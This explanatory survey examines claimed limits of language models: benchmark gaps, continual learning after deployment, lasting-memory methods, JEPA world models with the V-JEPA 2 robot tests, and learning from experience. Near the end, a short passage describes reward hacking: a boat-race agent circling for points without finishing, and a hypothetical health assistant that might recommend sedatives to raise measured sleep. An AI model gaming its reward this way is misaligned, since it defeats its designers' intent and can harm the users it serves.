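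One of Taylor's own forecasts erred in the other direction, by predicting too little progress. In 2023 she considered a puzzle that asked for a 20-word sequence with exact patterns of repetition. She wrote that she would not be surprised if a model solved that specific prompt by 2025, but that something similar that people find easy would probably remain unsolved. She later marked herself wrong and wrote that she had underestimated reasoning models.

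A gap that has closed on a test may remain in practice. The survey of reasoning failures that Live Science reported in February 2026 lists three problems with current benchmarks: rewording a question can change the result, test questions leak into training data, and most tests check only the final answer. Disguised planning problems address the first two, and on them the gap had narrowed but not closed by late 2025. The survey also found that models still struggle to check claims that depend on several facts and to solve problems composed of simpler ones.

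Other claimed weaknesses have persisted partly because none of these four tests measures them. All four use only words or a screen, so they don't test physical skill. Each also starts afresh, so a system can get a perfect score without remembering anything the next day.

| Claim | How far the gap closed | What closed it | What the critic said afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text cannot teach that an object moves with its table | closed for the question itself | scale | LeCun: text still holds too little information about the world |
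| LLMs cannot plan | ordinary small problems nearly solved, disguised ones still harder in 2025 | reinforcement learning with a chain of thought | Kambhampati's group: a reasoning model is a different kind of system |
| Reasoning models collapse on long puzzles | million-step puzzle solved when the procedure is given | harness with voting; removing impossible puzzles | Marcus: LLMs cannot replace conventional algorithms |
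| LLMs cannot solve new ARC grid puzzles | mostly closed on two versions | reinforcement learning and more computation per answer; a harness in Greenblatt's test | Chollet: o3 was a breakthrough, but not AGI |
| AI will explore new games less efficiently than people | closed for the games in ARC-AGI-3 | a new model, and a harness that kept its reasoning | ARC Prize: the expectation was wrong, but the games are too simple to prove AGI |

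## Can language models learn lastingly after they are deployed?

As models have passed tests of planning and reasoning, many sceptics have shifted to arguing that LLMs lack continual learning, which those tests do not measure. Continual learning is the ability to acquire lasting knowledge and skill after deployment without retraining from scratch. Because an LLM's weights stay frozen during use, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares it to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

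Developers have reasons to keep a deployed model's weights frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) points out that if every conversation changed the model, hostile users could make it racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget much of its training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi adds that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid. The fact that commercial models do not learn from their users is therefore weak evidence that they cannot.

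### Patel's saxophone and Lambert's reply

Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the argument in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated them five out of ten. It bothered him that they did not improve. When he wrote an essay with a model and replaced its bad paragraphs with his own, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost everything it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

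Patel argued that written instructions do not solve this. If a saxophone teacher sent each pupil away at the first mistake and gave the next a page of notes about what went wrong, no pupil would learn to play, however good the notes became. Patel had seen something similar in Claude Code, which summarises long sessions to save space. It sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it.

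In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds an argument based on what AI companies buy. They pay for large numbers of practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He reasons that this would be a waste of money if models could soon learn such things on the job. It might not be, because teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on local knowledge. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that a network could easily learn this. Patel replies that nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

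Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks Patel wants LLMs to resemble people when they only need to be useful, and he compares them to aircraft, whose designers stopped copying birds. He wrote that LLM systems will learn continually, though not in the way people do. Models already pick up subtle context quickly, and he expected further scaling and better memory features to make the result indistinguishable from human learning. Lambert also considers existing systems to be AGI, so he and Patel disagree about what counts as AGI as well as whether continual learning is an obstacle to it.

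Ryan Greenblatt, who had built the early ARC program around GPT-4o, took a position between them in a comment on Patel's essay. He suggested that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but he saw both as shrinking differences of degree. For Patel's podcast tasks, he thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, if a company offered it in a convenient form.

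Patel's ratings describe the models of early 2025 and are weak evidence about later ones. His point about the end of the session applies however good the model is, unless the session can go on for months.

### Could six months of work fit into the context window?

Patel sets out the case for very long sessions in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, a company could keep six months of experience in the model's context window without changing its weights. Models learn far more from each example in context than in training, and context windows have been growing.

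His main objection is the cost of storage. As a transformer reads, it saves intermediate results for every token in what engineers call the KV cache, so that later tokens can draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, the cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token. Training, by contrast, compressed 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each:

(70 × 10⁹ × 16 bits) / (15 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 0.075 bits per token

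The cache therefore uses about 35 million times as much space per token as the weights do. Patel estimates that an hour of video is around a million tokens, so video of six months of work, about a thousand hours, would come to a billion tokens and take up 320 terabytes of cache. Text alone would need much less, and newer designs make the cache much smaller. Patel also argues that compression is useful in itself, because people get better at a job by forming general intuitions about it and forgetting most of the details.

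*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that combining context with written notes can replace weight updates, which use more resources, for most practical purposes. Whether this is true depends on how much a model with fixed weights can learn from text.

### Byrnes's argument that imitation does not teach learning

Steven Byrnes stated his doubts about this more precisely in March 2026. He uses "continual learning" to mean the way AlphaZero changed over millions of games as it taught itself chess and Go, or the way a 15-year-old becomes an expert by 35, which involves more than keeping track of information. He says no set of notes would let the 15-year-old skip those 20 years.

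His main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned Atari games by playing them. For each situation s and action a, the network gives an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to come. After a move that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, training shifts the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next possible actions a′, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Each shift changes the network's weights, so the program plays a little differently from then on. Byrnes then asks whether a transformer could learn to do the same by watching.

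1. Train a transformer to predict the program's moves over its first million steps, as it goes from random play to skilled play.
2. Freeze the transformer and have it play by making the moves it predicts.
3. The original program would go on improving over the next ten million moves, and would find strategies it had never used before.
4. To match that, the transformer would have to work out how the program's weights would have changed. It would have to do so in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading its input, because its own weights no longer change.
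5. Byrnes considers this hopeless in practice for millions of updates that build on one another. The transformer would copy the skill that the program had shown and would not copy its way of learning.

Byrnes says this would be true even if all ten million moves fitted into the context window. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would succeed because it considers every possible program, including the one doing the learning, but a transformer can represent only what its forward pass can compute. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few learning updates in its activations, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. He therefore expects LLMs to keep up with people over a minute, in which people learn little, but to fall behind over years.

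One commenter restated the argument so that it also covers LLMs trained with reinforcement learning, which developers now use alongside imitation. In this version, a transformer with a given number of layers can carry out only about that many successive learning steps in one pass, however its weights were trained. The limit then comes from the frozen transformer rather than from imitation specifically.

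Some experiments appear to contradict Byrnes. In work on "algorithm distillation", which began at DeepMind in 2022, researchers trained transformers on the records of programs that were learning a task, and reported that the transformers had learned how to learn. Byrnes suspects that they had mostly learned the task, just as someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a video game opponent can then win in five minutes by copying the friend's strategy. He proposed ending the training records before the teacher reaches its best play, then checking whether the transformer goes on to overtake it. A commenter who had cited one paper as showing this kind of overtaking withdrew the claim after rechecking its graph. Another commenter reported that a small recurrent network, trained to imitate 50 rounds of a standard method of choosing between slot machines, continued to learn properly when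 run for 100. This does go beyond the training records, but 50 extra rounds are far from the millions of updates that Byrnes has in mind.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In the discussion that followed, Byrnes described an experiment that nobody has carried out. Researchers would remove all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from an LLM's training data. Linear algebra is the mathematics of matrices, grids of numbers that can represent a rotation or a set of equations. After training the model, they would put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it to solve hard problems that are not in the books and to develop the subject further. Byrnes firmly predicts that the model would fail.

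He bases this on how the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector v that M only stretches or shrinks, so that Mv = λv for some number λ. To understand this, a reader must know what multiplying a matrix by a vector means, which requires knowing what a matrix is. Within one forward pass, a layer can work out an idea only after earlier layers have worked out the ideas it depends on, and the number of layers is limited. Results also cannot travel back down the layers, so what layer 30 has worked out at one word is not available to layer 5 at a later word.

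After the model writes a token, the next pass starts again at the first layer with the same weights, and the textbook is as foreign to it as before. A person would also find the same books baffling at first, but her brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can read a sentence she couldn't understand on the first day.

Byrnes thinks everyday experience with LLMs fits his prediction. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle with unusual private code. Each of these could have another explanation. Good pretraining data would be worth buying even if models learned well in context, because the company pays for it once and every user benefits. A model may fail on private code because its harness did not give it the right files.

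### What the replies establish

The most persistent critic in the discussion agreed that current LLMs are bad at this, but not that they must be. A model's last layers choose the token that its first layers read next, so the text it writes carries results back to the first layers. After working out what a matrix is, the model could write a clear explanation. Later passes would read it quickly, and its cached results would serve much the same purpose as changed weights.

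Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain clear explanations, and that anything the model writes only makes the textbook longer. He believes no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model with no prior training in linear algebra. The critic replied that reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, make several attempts, and detect when one had not helped. The critic expected this process to be slow and messy, as the human discovery of linear algebra was.

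Theorems about chain of thought show that, in principle, writing out text removes the limit on how many successive steps a model can take. Byrnes grants this, and compares it to someone who follows the instructions of a computer program without understanding what the program does. The remaining dispute is over how much of the subject the model must understand in each pass. Suppose it has to check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It multiplies and adds along each row, gets (3, 3), and finds that this is 3 × (1, 1). Each step needs one rule from the book and a little arithmetic, so a model could plausibly do this even if it had never seen a matrix in training. Finding a new theorem is different, because there is no list of steps to follow and the useful idea could be anywhere in the book. The reply is therefore convincing for applying an unfamiliar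 subject, but Byrnes's argument is stronger for extending one. Researchers could run a small version of the experiment, since they already train models on text from before a chosen date.

The same critic doubted that the ability matters much for automating AI research, which can draw on well-developed statistics, computer science and engineering. Models know these fields from training, and many improvements may need no new concepts. Byrnes says something similar about programming. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code, about a hundred years of reading day and night, could do the eight-hour tasks in METR's suite without learning anything new. He means that success on such tasks is no evidence of learning. But if stored knowledge is enough for a day of skilled work, a system might meet an economic definition of AGI without the kind of learning he describes.

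Byrnes limits his argument to frozen models. If a developer's program keeps collecting new data and updating the weights, that program does the learning, and the argument does not apply to it. He separately predicts that a closed group of LLMs could not invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights, but he does not argue for this at length.

### Methods for adding lasting memory

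Developers and researchers have proposed remedies that differ in what they change. Most of the results below come from the inventors' own tests.

| Method | What changes | Size of model tested | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and retrieval | files outside the model | full-size commercial models | 39% improvement on Anthropic's internal test of search agents, combined with pruning of the context |
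| LoRA fine-tuning | small matrices added to the weights | 7 billion weights | learned less than full fine-tuning, and forgot less |
| SEAL | added matrices, trained on text the model writes | 7 billion | 47% on questions about passages it could no longer see, against 33.5% after training on the passages alone |
| Self-distillation | the model's own weights | 7 billion | learned several skills in turn without losing earlier ones |
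| End-to-end test-time training | some of the weights, while reading | 3 billion | kept up with full attention in predicting texts of up to 128,000 tokens |
| Titans | a small memory network | up to 760 million | found facts in texts of over 2 million tokens |
| HOPE (Nested Learning) | groups of weights that change at different speeds | up to 1.3 billion | about 57% on a set of language tests, against 52% for a transformer |
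| Doc-to-LoRA | added matrices, which a second network produces | 2 billion | almost always recalled a fact hidden in a text over four times longer than its context window |

Notes and retrieval work with any model and preserve facts well, such as a customer's address or the reason for a design decision. Patel's saxophone example is an objection to using them for skills.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, which causes a different problem. The same weights support many abilities, and a training step is calculated to improve performance only on the new examples, not the old ones. Researchers discovered over 35 years ago that this could erase what a small network had learned, and named the problem catastrophic forgetting. Transformer reports some evidence that larger LLMs forget more than smaller ones. Developers reduce the damage by mixing older data with the new, which costs much less than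 retraining from scratch.

They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer replaces a matrix of weights W with

W + BA

and trains only B and A, which are long and thin. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the addition has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. That is enough to adjust a style or add a modest skill. But in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Dan Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning usually taught a model more programming and mathematics.

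A system that learns on the job also has to turn its experience into training material. SEAL, which MIT researchers published in 2025, trains a model to write its own study notes and then fine-tunes it on them. It still lost earlier knowledge as the number of updates grew. Patel prefers on-policy self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and pupil. The teacher has the full record c of a long session in its context and the pupil does not. The pupil attempts a task x, and at each token yₜ of its answer, training reduces the gap between their predictions:

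p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) → p(yₜ | c, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

After enough of this training, the pupil acts as if it remembered the session. The method gives feedback on every token and doesn't need a program that can score the result. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found much less forgetting with a version of this method. But the teacher can pass on only what it learned in context. If Byrnes is right that a frozen model cannot master linear algebra from textbooks, self-distillation has no such mastery to transfer.

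In test-time training, a model updates some of its weights while it works on a problem. In 2024, another group at MIT fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on the examples in each ARC task before it answered, and the model reached 53% on a public set. The group discarded the changes after each task. The end-to-end version in the table trains part of its network on the text as it reads. It predicts long texts well, but in its developers' tests it was much worse than full attention at finding one particular detail.

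Google's Titans design puts a small memory network M beside a frozen main model. For each piece of text, the memory receives a key k and tries to produce the matching value v. Leaving out one term that carries surprise over from earlier tokens, the update is

M ← (1 − α)M − θ∇‖M(k) − v‖²

The last part is large when the memory's prediction is badly wrong, so surprising text changes the memory most, while α makes old content fade. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, extends the idea to several groups of weights. Fast-updating groups take in new information at once, while slow-updating ones preserve what the model has already learned. Google built its HOPE model this way.

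Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably made the model "forget a little bit less". Google had not tested whether HOPE could learn new skills in realistic conditions, and people still had to prepare its data. Liu thinks a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from arbitrary experience and work out which problem it is trying to solve. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, said he doubted his results were enough.

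Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, avoids slow fine-tuning. A second network, trained in advance on many documents, reads a new document and produces the matrices B and A in a single step. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context window. Byrnes does not count this as continual learning in his sense. The published tests support him so far, because they measure whether the model can recall what a document contains, not whether it can develop a new subject from it.

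These methods seem to have different strengths. In July 2026, researchers compared several families of them and found that distillation built up knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Online reinforcement learning was best at adapting to changed facts, but noisy rewards easily misled it. Compressing the context saved computation but did little to help models learn new tasks.

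### What companies have promised and delivered

Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about its difficulty. Patel forecast in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

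The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude save text outside the model. Google lets business customers of its Vertex AI service adapt Gemini with LoRA, which changes weights, but the customer has to prepare the examples and start the training. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* considers a case in which Anthropic adds successful Claude Code sessions to the training of a new model every month. It objects that this is still periodic retraining by the developer, and that the individual agent learns nothing between releases.

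A commercial model called Tab, in the programming tool Cursor, comes closer. It suggests edits and keeps training on which ones programmers accept. In September 2025 the company reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them 28% more often. Regular weight updates from live use can therefore work in a product. However, Patel points out in his essay that Tab learns a single task from more than 400 million requests a day, while a new employee learns many tasks from a few corrections. He knew of no product that learned different things for different users in this way.

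The start-up Engram is trying to build a language model that keeps learning after it is deployed. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, its founders, Biderman and Jessy Lin, describe a future in which everyone has a model that is always training, and models can recall a company's private data as well as they recall the capital of France. Sequoia is a venture capital firm, and the interview describes the founders' aims.

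Patel's view of the technical problem has changed. In June 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into LLMs and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job the way a person does. In his later essay he no longer thinks architecture is the main bottleneck. He imagines an AI at the end of 2027 that works with someone for a week, gets a thumbs up, and distils what it learned into the weights of the model that everyone uses. But in August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he still argued that AI cannot do whole jobs as well as people if it has to pass notes from one session to the next.

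### A result that would close the gap

None of the tests in the table follows a model through weeks of changing work. A convincing one would start with work that the model cannot know from training, such as maintaining a company's private software in a newly invented programming language. Two copies of the same model would do it for twelve weeks with equal computing budgets. One would have frozen weights and the best available notes and retrieval, and the other would also update its weights. Both would get new tasks every week, so that remembering old answers would not help. If U is the success rate of the updating copy and F that of the frozen one, the benefit of updating is

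(U in week 12 − U in week 1) − (F in week 12 − F in week 1)

Suppose the frozen copy improves from 40% to 55% and the updating copy from 40% to 75%. Notes then account for 15 points, and changing the weights adds another 20. The researchers would also repeat a broad set of older tests to check that the updating copy had not lost skills in, say, law or French. Finally, they would delete the updating copy's notes and session records and test it again. If its advantage remained, the learning would be in the weights. They would need several independent runs, because a single series of updates could succeed by luck.

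If the frozen copy improved as quickly as newly hired programmers and was still improving in the twelfth week, Lambert would be right that systems can learn on the job without learning as people do. Frozen weights would then no longer be a reason to think that LLMs cannot do such work. Byrnes could reply that a new programming language recombines familiar ideas. Testing his stronger claim would require work that depends on a body of concepts as foreign to the model as linear algebra would be to one that had never seen a matrix.

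## Could models of the physical world or learning from experience succeed where text prediction fails?

An LLM that kept learning after deployment would still have learned mostly by predicting text. LeCun thinks a machine should learn to predict what its actions will do to the world. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026, thinks it should learn by trial and error, without imitating people. Each has raised over $1 billion for a company to pursue his idea. Transformer describes these as related but separable bets, so one could succeed while the other fails.

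### LeCun's six modules

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes a design with six modules. Suppose a car built this way comes to a snowy junction.

- The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, in this case driving.
- The perception module estimates where the road and the other cars are.
- The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as braking gently and then turning.
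- The world model predicts what would follow, including the possibility that another car fails to stop.
- The cost module turns each predicted future into a single number, the expected discomfort. One part, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by the designers and covers things like damage. Another part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost further ahead.
- The short-term memory holds current and predicted states along with their costs.

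The actor revises its sequence until the predicted cost is as low as possible. The car then carries out the first action, and the cycle repeats. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means software can calculate how a small change in the steering would change the predicted cost. The car could then improve a plan by gradient descent, changing the actions instead of the weights.

Long plans need a hierarchy. In Meta AI's example of a cook making crêpes, nobody can predict the path of the cook's hand a minute ahead, but it is easy to predict that the cook will mix the batter, pour it and flip the crêpe. A high-level world model would plan these stages, and each stage would become a goal for a lower-level model that predicts hand movements. Meta AI acknowledged that LeCun had yet to define how to train the critic, build the configurator and use the memory.

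### Predicting a summary instead of pixels

A program that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict everything in the frame. If the car passes a tree, that includes the position of every leaf, which is unpredictable and of no use to a driver. LeCun's alternative for the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns each observation o into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A predictor P then estimates the next embedding from the current one and the action a. In a recent version that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) applies to robots, training lowers the average of

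‖P(E(oₖ), aₖ) − E(oₖ₊₁)‖² + λR(E)

The first term measures the gap between the predicted embedding and the embedding of what happened. Because the network never has to reconstruct the scene, the encoder can omit the leaves.

On its own, the first term has a useless solution. If the encoder gives every scene the same embedding, the prediction is always perfect and the network has learned nothing, which researchers call collapse. The term R(E) penalises embeddings that don't spread out, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Other versions use a slowly updated copy of the encoder to produce the targets. Preventing collapse has been difficult in practice, and French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls JEPA systems "notoriously fragile".

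Uncertainty is another difficulty. At the junction, the other car may stop or drive on. A predictor that gives one answer tends towards a compromise between the two futures, which may match neither. LeCun's proposal adds an extra input, z, whose different values produce different futures. But *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes the original JEPA predictor as deterministic and notes that a probabilistic version has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments. LLMs avoid this problem with text because they output probabilities.

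### The V-JEPA 2 robot

LeCun's group at Meta tested a JEPA on real robots in 2025. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe three stages:

1. They trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. This stage involved no actions.
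2. They froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of the arm's position. Nothing in the data indicated what the arm was supposed to do or whether it had succeeded.
3. They gave the robot a photograph of the goal. For each move, the program sampled 800 possibilities, predicted the embedding that each would lead to, and concentrated the next round of sampling around those closest to the goal. After ten rounds, the arm made the chosen move and the program planned again from a new image.

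The researchers then ran ten trials per task with arms in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared the results with those of Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the full collection that their 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
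| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 75% | 15% |
| Move a box while holding it | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

In one laboratory, Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each move and never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and completed 80% of these tasks with the cup and 50% with the box. This supports LeCun's view that generating full images is a poor way to plan, although the team that built V-JEPA 2 also ran the Cosmos tests.

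The success rates are imprecise, since 16 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. The robot even did better at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though picking up and placing includes a grasp. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

The researchers also did part of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. They explain that as plans get longer, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. The task took 18 moves, so even ten options per move would give 10¹⁸ possible sequences.

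This robot implemented only part of the 2022 design. It had perception and a world model but no critic or configurator, its actor was a sampling procedure, and its cost was the distance to a photograph. Its predictor was a transformer that produced embeddings one after another and learned partly by teacher forcing, as LLMs do. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a network should predict, but little evidence about whether robots need a different kind of network. It also doesn't show that an LLM-based robot would have done worse, since neither Octo nor Cosmos is an LLM.

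### Newer JEPAs and AMI Labs

Papers from 2026 address this robot's weaknesses. *LeWorldModel* (March 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels, without pretraining the encoder or keeping a slowly updated copy of it. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains a hierarchy of world models to plan from images. The hierarchy is the part of LeCun's design meant to make long plans possible. *LeWAM* (2026) combines a JEPA with a network that generates actions. Its researchers tested it on physical robots after collecting data on those robots, whereas V-JEPA 2 had to work in laboratories that were not in its training data.

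*Counterfactual World Models*, published in November 2026 by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, studies a question an agent must answer to learn from a mistake, which is what would have happened if it had acted differently in the same circumstances. Suppose a world model predicts that a boat steering straight ahead will travel 10 metres forward, but a hidden current also pushes it 2 metres to the right. The model predicts that steering left would have taken the boat 9 metres forward and 3 metres to the left. Adding the difference between the two predictions to what actually happened gives 9 metres forward and 1 metre to the left, which accounts for the current.

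The three researchers prove that a world model trained only on what happened cannot answer such questions by itself, whatever its size or amount of data. Their correction requires no retraining, and on four simulators it raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It works when actions and disturbances act as separate forces over short periods, and can fail where the outcome changes abruptly.

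According to Playtech's *O metodă inspirată de o idee veche de 300 de ani*, Balestriero and LeCun both list AMI Labs among their affiliations on this paper. The company has revealed little. On its website, AMI Labs says it wants to build systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory and can reason and plan, and it promises open publications. The News International reported in March 2026 that LeCun planned a "universal world model" but gave no date for a first version. In September, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models and co-wrote *V-JEPA 2*, said the company was in a "research and building phase". By December 2026, AMI's public research seems to consist of academic papers on parts of the design, none of which demonstrates anything close to the system the company wants to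 build.

### Do next-token predictors form world models anyway?

LeCun's case for a new design is weaker if LLMs develop an internal simulator by themselves. Some of the clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained on one kind of sequence, because researchers know exactly what the correct world model would be.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the Othello model in 2022 on about 20 million randomly generated games, and it almost always predicted a legal next move. They tested whether it kept track of the board by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts the piece on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right far more often on the trained model than on an untrained one.

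A probe can find information that a model never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's activity so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on that board. This showed that the model was using the position of the pieces to choose a move.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues applied stricter tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed a possible turn, and an ordinary probe could usually recover the current intersection. But when two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a model with a correct map should accept the same onward routes after both, and these models often did not. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's routes, it contained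 streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others.

The bad map also caused practical failures. When the researchers forced a detour on about 1% of turns, a model trained on shortest routes completed only about two-thirds of its journeys. A model trained on random routes did far better. So the type of training data made a big difference, even though every model learned by predicting the next turn.

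In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the force acting on each planet. This should be easy for a model that has learned Newton's law of gravity, because the law determines both the orbits and the forces. But the model's forces were inaccurate, and when the researchers searched for a short formula that matched them, they got a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems. Unlike probes, this test measures what a model can easily learn next.

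The same paper returned to Othello and found that models further trained to output the whole board often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal next moves unchanged. The models had learned enough of the board for their original training task.

These results suggest that next-token predictors can form internal models, but that accurate prediction does not prove those models correct. They do not favour JEPA, because none of the studies included one, and a JEPA is also trained to predict, so one trained on orbits might learn the same shortcuts. The studies also used small models trained on a single kind of data. GPT-6 Astra's simulators for the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence that a large LLM can sometimes build a world model outside its weights.

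### Learning without human data

Silver's precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone. For each position, a network estimates a probability p for every move and a value v, the expected result. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead and produces better move probabilities π. After the game, training adjusts the weights to lower

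(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and the sum covers the possible moves. The network thus learns to predict who will win and to choose at once the moves it previously found only by searching. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after four hours on thousands of specialised chips. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six. In 2019, DeepMind's MuZero reached a similar standard by searching with a learned model of how the games worked instead of the rules. MuZero therefore combined a world model, which LeCun now emphasises, with learning from experience, which Silver emphasises.

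In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton argue that AI based on human data is approaching a limit. They say that developers have already used most of the best human material in mathematics, programming and science, and that imitation cannot produce insights people have not had. They expect future agents to learn from one long stream of experience, to interact with the world through sensors and tools as well as text, and to plan in ways that people did not teach them. The agents' rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, might learn over months from its user's sleep, heart rate and activity.

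Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, which he presented in 2025. An option is a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach a door. The agent would repeat these steps throughout its life:

1. It constructs a feature from its observations, such as a detector for open doors.
2. It sets itself the task of making that feature occur.
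3. It learns an option that does so.
4. It learns a model of where the option leads and what reward it brings.
5. It plans with these models, so that one step in a plan can be "open the door" instead of a thousand muscle movements.

Options that prove useful become the basis for further features. OaK needs networks that can learn indefinitely, which ordinary ones cannot do. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented this decline. Nobody has yet built a complete OaK agent with abilities comparable to an LLM's.

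Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised its money in April 2026. Transformer reports that it has no product and probably won't have one for some time. Silver is betting that superintelligence will emerge from systems that learn by experience and play, without human data.

### Objections to both programmes

LeCun himself doubts that a system can learn most of what it needs through reinforcement learning. In slides for a physics colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimated that pure reinforcement learning provides a few bits of information for some samples, while predicting video provides millions of bits per sample. AlphaZero played about 44 million games to learn chess. A win, loss or draw carries at most 1.6 bits, so the results of all those games came to under 9 megabytes. They were enough because the search also supplied a training target for every move and because simulated games can be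 played quickly. Someone playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. No simulator reproduces a household as exactly as a program reproduces chess.

Games also provide a clear score, which most of life lacks. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents in a boat race circled collecting points and never finished. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine many measured signals into a reward and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. That would help with mistakes the user notices, but a health assistant rewarded for hours of sleep might recommend sedatives, and the harm could take months to appear.

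World models are short of data on actions and their consequences. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To collect more data, start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. V-JEPA 2 suggests a way round the shortage. After it had trained on a million hours of ordinary video, 62 hours of robot video were enough for it to guide a robot, but only through a few seconds of movement at a table.

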